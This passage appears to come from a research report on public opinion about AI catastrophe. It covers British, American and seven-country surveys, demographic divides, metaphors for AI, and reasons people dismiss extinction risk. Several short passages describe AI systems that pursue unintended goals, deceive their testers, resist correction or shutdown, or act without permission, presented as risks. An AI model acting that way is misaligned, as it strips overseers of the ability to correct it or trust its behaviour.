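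The arithmetic doesn't explain why Clearer Thinking found no effect of politics. A gap of 17 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, which would usually be detectable in a sample of 403. One possible reason is that the regression included three measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social) that overlap so much that it can be hard to isolate the effect of any one. But Travis M. also checked each concern separately, and conservatism was notably correlated with only two of the 16. Conservatives were less worried about inequality and biased decisions, but not about superintelligence.

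Timing is the better explanation. Other surveys also found the parties almost equally worried in October 2025, and the wide gaps appeared only in 2026. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. claimed only that AI was not a partisan issue at the time of the survey. Palm and colleagues had found no effect of party in May 2024. That August, Rafe and colleagues found Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to be in Extreme Alarm, though more conservative people were slightly less likely to be.

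If Clearer Thinking repeated its study now, it would probably find that politics predicts concern about superintelligence. But a political gap like the one YouGov found would raise the variance explained by only about 3 percentage points, and all the traits together would still explain less than half of the differences between individuals.

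## Whether the same divisions appear outside the United States

Concern that AI could threaten humanity is as common in Britain as in the United States. The split between left and right that opened among Americans in 2026 is much less evident abroad. Rural doubts about AI's benefits also appear in Britain, but young people seem less pessimistic there than in the United States. These comparisons are more reliable for milder attitudes than for fear of catastrophe, because most surveys outside the United States cover general unease or regulation, and few break down concern about extinction by age, party or place.

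### Catastrophe concern in Britain

On December 4, 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 British adults how concerned they were that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Twenty-nine percent were very concerned, 45% were somewhat concerned, and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. Nine months later, Quinnipiac used similarly mild wording in the United States and found that nearly the same share, 73%, were very or somewhat concerned. More Americans than Britons were very concerned (38%).

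The British poll came before the summer's news about AI agents acting without permission, so a mild question can apparently produce a total above 70% without it. If Americans respond to such wording as Britons do, the wording explains most of the gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September. Alternatively, Britons may already have been more worried than Americans. British worry has grown since then, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026.

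YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, reported that 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when they thought about AI. Half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs. In another 2023 YouGov poll, 64% said the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier. About as many wanted plans for meteorites (62%), and far more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%).

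Everyday harms were still the most common concerns in Britain in 2026. In a June survey by the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, 81% of adults said AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, and 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent.

### An experiment in seven countries

The broadest international evidence is about regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dynata, an online survey panel company, interviewed just over 2,000 people in each country in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

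The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features a computer assigns at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. It was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Because of the random assignment, the safety and innovation proposals were otherwise alike on average, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

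The main statistic, the marginal mean, is how often respondents chose a proposal when it had a given feature. They picked one proposal from every pair, so a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%. Respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that featured safety and about 44% of those that featured innovation, a difference of 12 points.

That understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, and these pairs pull the average toward 50%. If *x* is the percentage who chose safety when the aims differed, then

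0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *x* = 56,

which makes *x* about 60%. Respondents also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points each on the original measure.

Safety's lead was largest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, smaller in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents clearly preferred rules made by governments to those made by firms, and national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to technology firms.

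None of this measures fear of catastrophe, since people who worry about police surveillance or software managing their work also have good reason to choose safety. Safety's lead was about as large for the workplace as for warfare, where one danger is losing human control over weapons, so respondents seem to have wanted caution in general. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety more strongly. People who fear extinction therefore probably favor safety too, but many people who favor safety may never have thought about extinction.

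### Left and right

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's left-right ideology and how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Ideology also made little difference to participants' choices in the experiment. The study measured ideology by averaging answers to three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so it reflects economic views rather than party loyalty.

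Combining seven countries could have hidden an ideological gap among Americans of almost a full point on the seven-point scale. If only Americans had disagreed along ideological lines, averaging them with six other countries would have shrunk their gap to about a seventh of its size. Judging by the standard errors for other traits, a difference between ideological groups in the combined data had to reach about 0.14 points to be statistically significant.

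American surveys that autumn also found the parties close together, so there was probably little political division to miss. A gap between American liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction appeared later, in YouGov's polling, and a survey from December 2025 can't show whether other countries have since moved the same way.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Writing in March, they also observed that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects followed existing political divides. Both can be right, since voters may hold different beliefs before politicians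 start to campaign on them.

Left-wing unease about AI extends beyond the United States, though perhaps not very far. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a survey by the polling company Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Majorities of progressive voters in the United States and Britain, as high as 57%, considered AI harmful. Comparable voters in countries such as Hungary were less negative.

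In Britain, people who distrust those in power seem to worry more about AI. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* used a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025, when Labour was in government. People who had voted Labour in 2024 but no longer supported it saw more risks in AI than those who had stayed, felt less protected and were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Among those who had left, people who no longer trusted the state to act tended to go to Reform UK, on the right, while people who still trusted it tended to go to the Greens, on the left. More in Common found a similar pattern for new technology in general. Labour voters were more trusting than others, and Reform supporters were less trusting of every institution that might introduce it.

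This fits the explanation that people worry more about AI when they distrust the party in power. An American president's opponents are mostly on one side of politics, so their distrust looks like a split between left and right. A British government has opponents on both sides, and former Labour voters were worried whether they had moved left or right. But many people may have left Labour for reasons such as the cost of living, and people who have lost faith in politicians may be wary of most new things. Diffusion also measured the perceived risk of AI in general, not fear of extinction. As in the United States, a change of government would be a better test.

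British voters divide between left and right over some AI policies. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, between 55% and 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green supported a tax on work done by AI, compared with 38% of Conservative and 34% of Reform voters. Left and right disagree about taxes on most things, so this is weak evidence that they view AI differently. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, part of the British Social Attitudes series, also treat political orientation as an influence on British attitudes to AI. British commentators were discussing a wider split by October 2026, when Sam Freedman's newsletter published *AI as the next political divide*, a guest post by the polling firm Focaldata.

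### Age and gender

Support for regulation rose with age in the seven-country survey. People aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher on the seven-point scale than otherwise similar people aged 18 to 34, a difference of more than a third of a standard deviation. American polls have produced conflicting results on whether younger or older adults want regulation more.

Young Americans were more likely than older ones to expect AI to be bad for their country, but under-35s were the most optimistic age group in a British poll from June 2026, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), based on interviews in April, also found university students more positive about AI than the general public.

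Thirty-four percent of British students told King's College London that AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. In the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, a third of British adults thought AI could put their job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50.

Young Americans, like young Britons, give different answers in different polls. Young adults in both countries may be more likely to expect both large benefits and large harms, so the results would depend on which one pollsters ask about. Young people may also be more pessimistic about AI in the United States than in Britain. A British poll that asked about extinction and reported the answers by age would show whether Britain has the 30-point age gap that YouGov found among Americans in 2023.

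The gender gap in unease about AI appears in both Britain and the United States. King's College London found British men more positive about AI than British women, and several American surveys found the same pattern. But the seven-country survey found no significant relationship between gender and support for regulation, so women's greater unease doesn't seem to make them more likely to support it.

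### Education, income and occupation

Better-educated and richer people support regulation more. In the seven-country survey, people with high education scored 0.66 points higher than otherwise similar people with low education, about the same as the gap between old and young. Occupation made no significant difference. Jacobs found much the same for pessimism about AI's political effects.

But people with the most advantages put less weight on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, which also more strongly preferred government rules to company rules. These results are consistent with the finding on regulation, since someone can want firm rules that also encourage innovation.

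Part of this gap between elites and others may reflect which countries the elites came from. Forty-eight percent of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indian and Chinese respondents were also the most likely to be highly educated. The elite group therefore probably overrepresented the two countries with the weakest preference for safety. China also had the strongest preference for government rules, which could help explain the elite gap on that question. The survey weights reduce the influence of educated Indians, but the Chinese weights are close to one and would barely change this imbalance. Comparing elites and others within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

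A weaker preference for safety among elites would still fit what Brauner and colleagues found in Germany, where AI experts saw less risk than the public did. But knowledge of AI differs from status, and in the seven-country survey, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else.

### City and countryside

In Britain, as in the United States, city residents expect more from new technology. More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology* describes a stark divide. People in London were especially optimistic about how technology could benefit them, while people in rural and post-industrial areas, and in most of Wales and Scotland, were more skeptical and more likely to think change was happening too fast.

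The resemblance to America is clearest for expected benefits. Agreement between the two countries about pace is less certain, because More in Common asked about technology generally, and some people who think life is changing too fast may have been thinking of online banking or self-service checkouts. A divide over the benefits of technology is also weak evidence of who fears extinction. The seven-country survey doesn't resolve the question either, because its analysis of support for regulation didn't compare urban and rural residents.

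### Differences between countries

General unease about AI can differ as much between countries as between groups within a country. In the Mandate survey, half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in the seven continental European countries. Jacobs's results for Denmark, Britain and the United States fit the same pattern.

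People in poorer countries have often been more enthusiastic about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 study of more than 10,000 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Respondents in richer countries mainly expressed worry and saw AI as futuristic, while those in poorer countries were more excited about its potential. South Koreans stood out for emphasizing its usefulness. That study predates ChatGPT, but India still had the lowest support for regulation in the December 2025 survey.

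Some form of worry about AI is now widespread. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) cites a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents who chose AI from a list of concerns may have had jobs, fake news or extinction in mind, so the result can't show which countries fear catastrophe most.

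The table gathers the results that come closest to being comparable. Only the first two rows concern catastrophe.

| Place | Source | Dates | Respondents | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | YouGov | December 4, 2025 | 1,287 adults, online | Concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 29% very, 45% somewhat |
| United States | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
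| Nine countries | Social Europe, from Mandate | not given | Nearly 14,000 people | Whether AI's effects on society are already negative | 50% in the United States, 46% in the United Kingdom, 35% in continental Europe |
| United Kingdom | City AM | June 2026 | British public | AI's effect on the country over three years | 31% positive, 28% negative |
| United Kingdom | King's College London | June 2026 | 2,055 adults | Whether AI has more risks or more benefits | 52% more risks, 34% more benefits |
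| Seven countries | Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 14,239 adults, online | Agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7 | China 5.59, United Kingdom 5.54, United States 5.40, Germany 5.30, Brazil 5.28, South Africa 5.07, India 4.77 |

*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, the source of the King's College London row, also reports that 48% saw more risks than benefits in October 2023. The 4-point rise since then is close to what chance could produce with samples of this size. General unease in the United States barely changed over the same period.

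The two British polls from June 2026 differ by 24 points in how many people gave the negative answer. In one, respondents weighed risks against benefits, while in the other they predicted what AI would do to the country within three years, and more of them answered neutrally or gave no firm opinion. That gap is larger than the 15 points between Americans and continental Europeans in Mandate's survey. Comparing one pollster's figure for Germany with another's for Canada could easily show a national difference that comes entirely from the wording.

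### Translation and habits of answering

The same survey question may mean slightly different things in different languages. Lundgren and Tallberg wrote their questionnaire in English, and professionals translated it into the other languages. The usual German and Chinese words for safety, *Sicherheit* and *anquan*, also mean security, so a proposal to protect people's safety may bring crime or national defense to mind more readily in those languages than in English.

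Comparisons within a country largely avoid the problem of translation, because older and younger Germans, for example, read the same German words. An age gap that appears in several countries is therefore better evidence than a difference between those countries' overall levels of concern. Translation can still interfere if a word has different associations for different generations, but that is a smaller problem than comparing answers given in different languages.

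People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than respondents elsewhere, which Lundgren and Tallberg think reflects a style of answering. China ranked first in support for regulation, perhaps partly because of this habit and partly because of who took part. After adjusting for age, education, income and several attitudes, Chinese support was about 0.3 points lower than British support. The forced choice in the conjoint experiment is more reliable for comparing countries, since a person who rates everything highly still has to pick one proposal.

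### Online panels

Dynata could interview only people with internet access who had joined its panels or its partners' panels. In India, 58% of respondents had a high level of education and only 5% had a low level. The company corrected for this with weights, counting some Indian respondents more than 17 times as much as the average one.

Such large weights make a sample much less precise. The table gives each country's effective sample size, estimated from the variance of the weights, which is the size of an unweighted random sample with the same precision.

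| Country | Respondents | Low education | Largest weight | Effective sample | Passed attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 10% | 4.2 | about 1,180 | 59% |
| China | 2,036 | 15% | 2.1 | about 1,930 | 69% |
| Germany | 2,010 | 12% | 1.5 | about 1,960 | 60% |
| India | 2,060 | 5% | 17.4 | about 310 | 47% |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 4% | 16.4 | about 310 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 3% | 16.4 | about 440 | 62% |
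| United States | 2,012 | 7% | 1.9 | about 1,910 | 57% |

For a yes-or-no question, the Indian sample has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the American one. A gap between two equal halves of the Indian sample would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. The British sample has a similar weakness, because only about 60 of its members had low education.

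Weighting can't fix every bias in the samples. Less-educated Indians who join online panels may have quite different views of AI from those who rarely go online, and counting the panel members more heavily would magnify the difference. Inattention is another problem, but it didn't rise or fall with national income. Respondents passed the attention check if they followed an instruction to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. South Africans did best and Indians worst, with Americans second from the bottom. The experiment's results were much the same among people who passed, so careless answers probably blurred the preferences without reversing them.

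Random recruitment reduces these problems but does not remove them. Verian's *Artificial intelligence January 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,427 British adults from a randomly recruited panel. Only 27% of them had not voted in the 2024 general election, compared with 46% of all British adults, so Verian had to give nonvoters more weight. People who avoid both elections and surveys may be the hardest to reach in any country.

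### Caution under authoritarian rule

In China, people may hesitate to contradict the government even in an anonymous online survey. Chinese respondents preferred government rules to company rules and national rules to international ones. They may sincerely hold these views, or they may have given the answers that seemed safest. The same doubt applies to their weak preference for safety over innovation, because the government promotes AI as a source of economic growth.

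Caution could distort answers about catastrophe in a less predictable way. Respondents might avoid saying that AI could escape human control because that could sound like criticism of national policy, yet agree that it needs strict regulation because that could sound like support for the authorities. Surveys might therefore understate concern about extinction and overstate support for regulation. Comparing China with a democracy could then make Chinese people seem to want strong rules against a danger they barely fear.

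Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether people are hiding a fear of AI catastrophe. They randomly divide respondents in two and show one half a list of, for example, four harmless statements. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI could escape human control and destroy humanity". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any particular one. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people would agree with the added statement. If far fewer agreed when asked directly, that would suggest people had been hiding their fear.

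## How people who fear AI catastrophe picture it

People who fear that AI will destroy humanity may imagine quite different events. Four scenarios recur when people describe the danger in their own words: AI turning against its makers, bad people using AI to do harm, people gradually giving up skills and decisions to AI, and a few companies or governments using it to gain control over everyone else. Few people explain every step from cause to disaster, and most of what is known comes from short remarks to pollsters and interviewers.

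### A machine that turns on its makers

In one picture of AI catastrophe, engineers build a machine smarter than themselves, it develops a will of its own and comes to see people as a threat, and it kills them. Some people express part of this story by comparing AI to an animal. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of Americans' metaphors for AI, including a gentle dog that might suddenly bite and a tame wolf. A South Korean software engineer quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* worried about intelligence itself, because humans had never dealt with anything smarter than they are.

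Prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also think that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The usual argument about unintended goals is that a system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, without ever suddenly turning against people. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behavior that scores well, rather than writing their goals by hand, and a system can learn to score well in ways they didn't want. Whatever its goal, it will usually get further if it stays switched on and has more resources. A system that plans better than people do might therefore deceive them or resist correction without hating anyone, and people could die because it used things they need to live.

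The difference affects what people find reassuring. Someone who fears a hostile machine may relax when a chatbot is polite and helpful. If the researchers are right, politeness is weak evidence of safety, because a system trained to please people would be polite whatever its goals.

Many Americans accept the broader idea that AI could cause harm nobody intended. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. An unintended outcome could just be pollution or unemployment, though, neither of which requires a machine with goals of its own.

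### A tool in the wrong hands

One fear is that AI might give criminals, terrorists or hostile governments new abilities, and that they might do more damage than anyone can contain. Most people's examples are far less severe than a catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* quotes a man in his forties who worried about criminals faking voices, stealing identities and framing innocent people.

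Researchers also take seriously the possibility that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe. In this scenario the AI does what its user wants, so keeping it away from dangerous people would remove the threat. That wouldn't be enough if AI systems can acquire goals nobody intended, because even well-meaning developers could lose control of them.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) found that most opinion was against AI in warfare in general. But when the consulting firm described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported the idea than opposed it, and they distinguished between AI that analyzes information and AI that makes the decision. The firm asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions between March 23 and April 3, recorded their spoken answers, transcribed them and sorted them by theme.

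The largest group in the Slingshot survey, at 33%, was concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation, and extinction was not among the main themes. Some people thought job losses had already gone too far to stop. Respondents spoke freely, so they could raise worries that a pollster would not have listed, but Slingshot Strategies still chose the topics, which included war, jobs and particular companies. Of the 16 quotations in its summary, 12 come from Democrats and 4 from Republicans, so the quotations are better evidence of how people reason than of how common each view is.

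### Slowly giving up skills and decisions

Some fear that people will use AI because it is convenient, stop practicing what it does for them, and eventually be unable to check its work or manage without it. An Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts told Anthropic about a fear of losing the ability to read without its help, and called thinking "the last frontier". A teacher told Pew Research Center that children need to struggle in order to learn, and that AI was taking the struggle away.

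This story could end in catastrophe if people handed over so many decisions to AI that they could never take them back, even though the AI attacks no one and may not want anything. Some researchers describe a similar process they call gradual disempowerment, in which governments and companies depend less and less on human workers and voters. Most laypeople's accounts stop much earlier, with people becoming lazier or less creative.

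YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025 and showed them 20 possible harms from AI. Fifty-six percent were at least somewhat worried that people would become unable to think for themselves, second only to the 64% worried about job loss. Few of them seem to be drawing on their own experience, since only about a fifth said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

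### A few companies or governments in control

Some people picture AI's owners using it to watch people, replace workers and collect the profits, until everyone else is too weak to object. A 39-year-old musician from California told Slingshot Strategies that AI was taking jobs and "funneling the money upward". A 79-year-old woman compared military AI to *1984*, George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, while 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier.

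The AI in this picture obeys its owners, and the danger comes from what they tell it to do. Researchers worry about almost the opposite, that nobody can make the AI obey. But some people connect the two worries. A 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey thought that companies driven by profit would take shortcuts on safety. A few others had noticed that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. These concerns are an important part of the researchers' case, because researchers have to explain why anyone would release a system that might be unsafe.

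### Metaphors for how AI works

Cheng and colleagues' metaphor study is the most systematic attempt to learn how Americans imagine AI. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in 12 monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed a sentence beginning "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers discarded 276 answers that resembled ChatGPT's writing and analyzed 11,790 metaphors.

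To group the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers read these groups and merged those that expressed the same idea, such as a chef combining ingredients and someone stringing thoughts together, which left 20. Finally, they added leftover metaphors that were close enough to a group's average, bringing the share of metaphors in a group to about 90%.

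The most common metaphors were tools such as calculators (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%). The table lists the metaphors for which Cheng and colleagues described differences between groups of people.

| Metaphor | Share of all metaphors | More common among |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 9% | Men, white people, people aged 18–37 |
| Robot | 8% | Women and non-binary people |
| Computer | 7% | Men |
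| Genie | 4% | Women and non-binary people, people of color, people aged 18–37 |
| Mirror | 4% | People aged 18–37 |
| Child | 4% | People aged 18–37 |
| Teacher | 3% | Men |
| Friend | 2% | Older people |
| Animal | 2% | People aged 18–37 |
| God | 1% | People of color |

These differences may be small. In a sample this large, a gap of about one percentage point in how often men and women mentioned robots would be statistically significant. About three of the 60 comparisons (20 metaphors, each compared by gender, race and age) would also be statistically significant by chance, so most of the table's 14 differences are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

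Threatening images were rare. About 17% of the metaphors compared AI to robots, animals, other life-forms, genies, gods or characters from folklore, the images in which AI could most easily get out of control. Many of these were friendly, such as a fairy godmother. The researchers also scored each metaphor's warmth by how closely its language resembled words like "kind" and "friendly", and only the metaphors from the 57 people who called AI a thief were cold on average. Individual scores can be badly wrong, though, as when "It grinds my gears" counted as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

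Human-like metaphors for AI tended to be slightly warmer, and people who used them trusted AI a little more, so picturing AI as human-like doesn't necessarily mean fearing it. Women were an exception. Their metaphors were more human-like than men's but less warm, and they trusted AI less. Older people trusted AI more than younger people did, which fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's finding that older people expect less harm from it.

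The study can't show how many people picture a catastrophe, because the question was about how AI works. Someone could compare AI to a calculator and still fear what a dictator would do with it. The answers also predate the alarming news of 2026.

### People or autonomous agents

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent chose people, 33% chose agents and 12% had no opinion. Misuse was the more common worry even though a summer of news about agents acting without permission should have made autonomous AI more prominent in people's minds.

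At least a quarter of adults must have been concerned about human survival while worrying more about people misusing AI than about AI agents, because 73% of those polled were concerned about survival and only 48% gave an answer other than misuse. Some of the 52% who chose misuse may have had lesser harms in mind, such as fraud, because the question didn't define harm to humanity.

Anthropic found the same order using a different method, a survey that let people express worry about each harm separately. More respondents worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". At least a quarter worried about each harm on the list, but a majority worried only about job loss, dependence and misinformation, so the share worried about AI going rogue was between a quarter and a half.

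The order changes when people answer in their own words. Pew asked respondents to write down the main reason for their rating of AI's risks. Among the 57% who rated the risks high, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% false information, 17% control and 11% criminal or other malicious use. Anthropic used its chatbot, Claude, to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and to sort their answers. Existential risk came up in 6.7% of the interviews, according to AIScroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*.

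| Picture | Pew, written answers (share of all adults) | Anthropic, interviews | Anthropic, US survey | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that turns on its makers | Control: 10% | Existential risk: 6.7% | AI going rogue: 25–50% | Agents: 33% |
| Tool in the wrong hands | Malicious use: 6% | Malicious use: 13.0% | Criminal use: 25–50% | People: 52% |
| Loss of skills and decisions | Abilities and relationships: 15% | Autonomy: 21.9%; lost thinking skills: 16.3% | Dependence: 56% | Not asked |
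| Companies or governments in control | Not given | Surveillance and privacy: 13.1% | Surveillance: 25–50% | Not asked |

The Pew column and Quinnipiac may conflict less than they seem to, even though Pew's column puts control ahead of misuse. Some people who wrote about control meant regulation, including a man in his sixties who expected laws to lag behind the technology. Pew also counted false information separately, and much of that involves people using AI to deceive. The interviews are a poor guide to public opinion because everyone in them used Claude, and some may have been reluctant to tell a company's chatbot that its technology could end the world.

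When asked to compare the two, more people fear misuse than an AI that pursues its own goals, probably because misuse is easier to imagine. Criminals and wars already exist, so a person only has to believe that AI will make them worse. Anthropic noted that the most common fears in its survey all had precedents in earlier technologies, but an AI that pursues its own goals has a precedent only in fiction.

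### *Terminator* and other films

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI. He described it as the one "where the robots came back and killed everybody" and thought people could relate to it, Fortune reports. Yet his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could imagine running up and down the interstate day and night. He didn't know where AI would end up and felt he could do nothing to control it.

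Films can help people grasp the danger by giving them a definite story instead of an abstract warning. A 62-year-old woman from Florida used fiction much as other people use history when she told Slingshot Strategies that she opposed AI in war partly because Hollywood's stories about it never end well.

The same stories can also make the danger easy to dismiss. *Terminator* has time travel and metal skeletons, and a person who knows those are invented may assume the rest is too. Theusch didn't call the threat fiction, but he spoke about the trucks in much more detail than about the robots. Films also suggest the wrong warning signs, so someone watching for hostile robots may not be alarmed by helpful software that has learned to deceive its testers.

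The plot of the film series is closer to the researchers' argument than its robots are. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer system attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off. Researchers worry about exactly this kind of resistance, although they don't think a system would have to become self-aware first. Theusch's summary left out the attempted shutdown, and many other viewers probably remember the robots best too.

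An experiment could test whether film imagery makes people take the risk seriously or dismiss it as fiction. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same warning about AI with a comparison to *Terminator*, with an explanation of unintended goals, or with neither. The first group should judge a catastrophe more likely than the third group does if the imagery makes people take the risk seriously, and less likely if it makes them dismiss it.

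### Which groups hold which picture

Fear of losing skills has the clearest links to particular groups. In Anthropic's American survey, 62% of people who never used AI at work were worried about dependence on it, compared with 46% of those who used it daily. Workers in arts and design were the most worried of any occupation, followed by educators. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, educators were at least two and a half times as likely as average to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably in their students.

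People on the left may be more likely to picture a few companies or governments in control. YouGov found Democrats much more concerned than Republicans about technology's effect on economic inequality. But people in both parties distrust powerful institutions. Slingshot Strategies heard both Democrats and Republicans praise Anthropic for refusing to help the US government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

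The other two pictures are harder to tie to any group. Women were more likely than men to compare AI to a robot, but that doesn't mean they expect robots to attack. Anthropic found that Americans' answers to most of its questions differed little by party, geography or education, though it asked them in late 2025, before the party gap in catastrophe concern opened. Theusch's remarks aren't evidence that rural people in particular think of killer robots, and Clearer Thinking found no notable link between living in a rural area and worrying about superintelligence.

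Having children may make any of these pictures more frightening without changing what people expect to happen. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped in the street when she read warnings of human extinction on her phone, just after taking her children to school in Washington. Kinder runs an organization that studies AI's effect on jobs and already knew a lot about the technology, but she told CNN that she had reacted as a mother. Her experience doesn't show whether parents are generally more afraid than other adults.

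## Why people dismiss AI catastrophe

Few Americans deny that AI could destroy humanity. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 7% saw no risk and 15% saw a small one, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. People who say the danger isn't worth worrying about often give narrower reasons, such as that it is far off or that other threats are worse. Many others have never thought about the idea.

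### Reasons people gave in 2023

In 2023 prominent AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published it. When the research organization Rethink Priorities put the statement to American adults, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

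Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey in which 1,101 Americans on Prolific explained their answers in writing. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed with the statement into themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. An explanation could fall under several themes. The researchers counted only what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

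| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | Climate change will kill us long before AI could |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are a bigger danger |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri still can't take down a text message reliably |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
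| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | A computer has no emotions, so it has no reason to take over |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people have watched too many films |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It couldn't kill anyone without one |

About half of the people who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, that AI wasn't a threat yet, or both (36.0% + 21.6% − 7.9% who said both). Neither reason implies that a catastrophe is impossible. Many objected specifically to putting AI in the same class as nuclear war, and might have accepted a more modest statement. Only about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed, wrote that AI would not cause extinction.

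Of the younger half, 43.3% said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Older people were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% to 19.1%), but that gap could easily be due to chance, because the researchers checked many themes and groups. They found few other differences, though the sample was too small to detect even some fairly large ones.

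The results are a rough guide to public opinion even for 2023. The sample was unweighted and young, with half of those who disagreed aged 30 or under. People may also give reasons they thought of after making up their minds, so answering a stated objection may not change their view.

No newer study seems to have sorted the public's reasons in this way, and the mix of reasons has probably changed. Since 2023 concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not among conservatives, so the people who still dismiss it probably lean further right than before. That may make them less likely to mention climate change. When YouGov asked in August 2025 which dangers were most likely to cause human extinction, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

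### Other dangers come first

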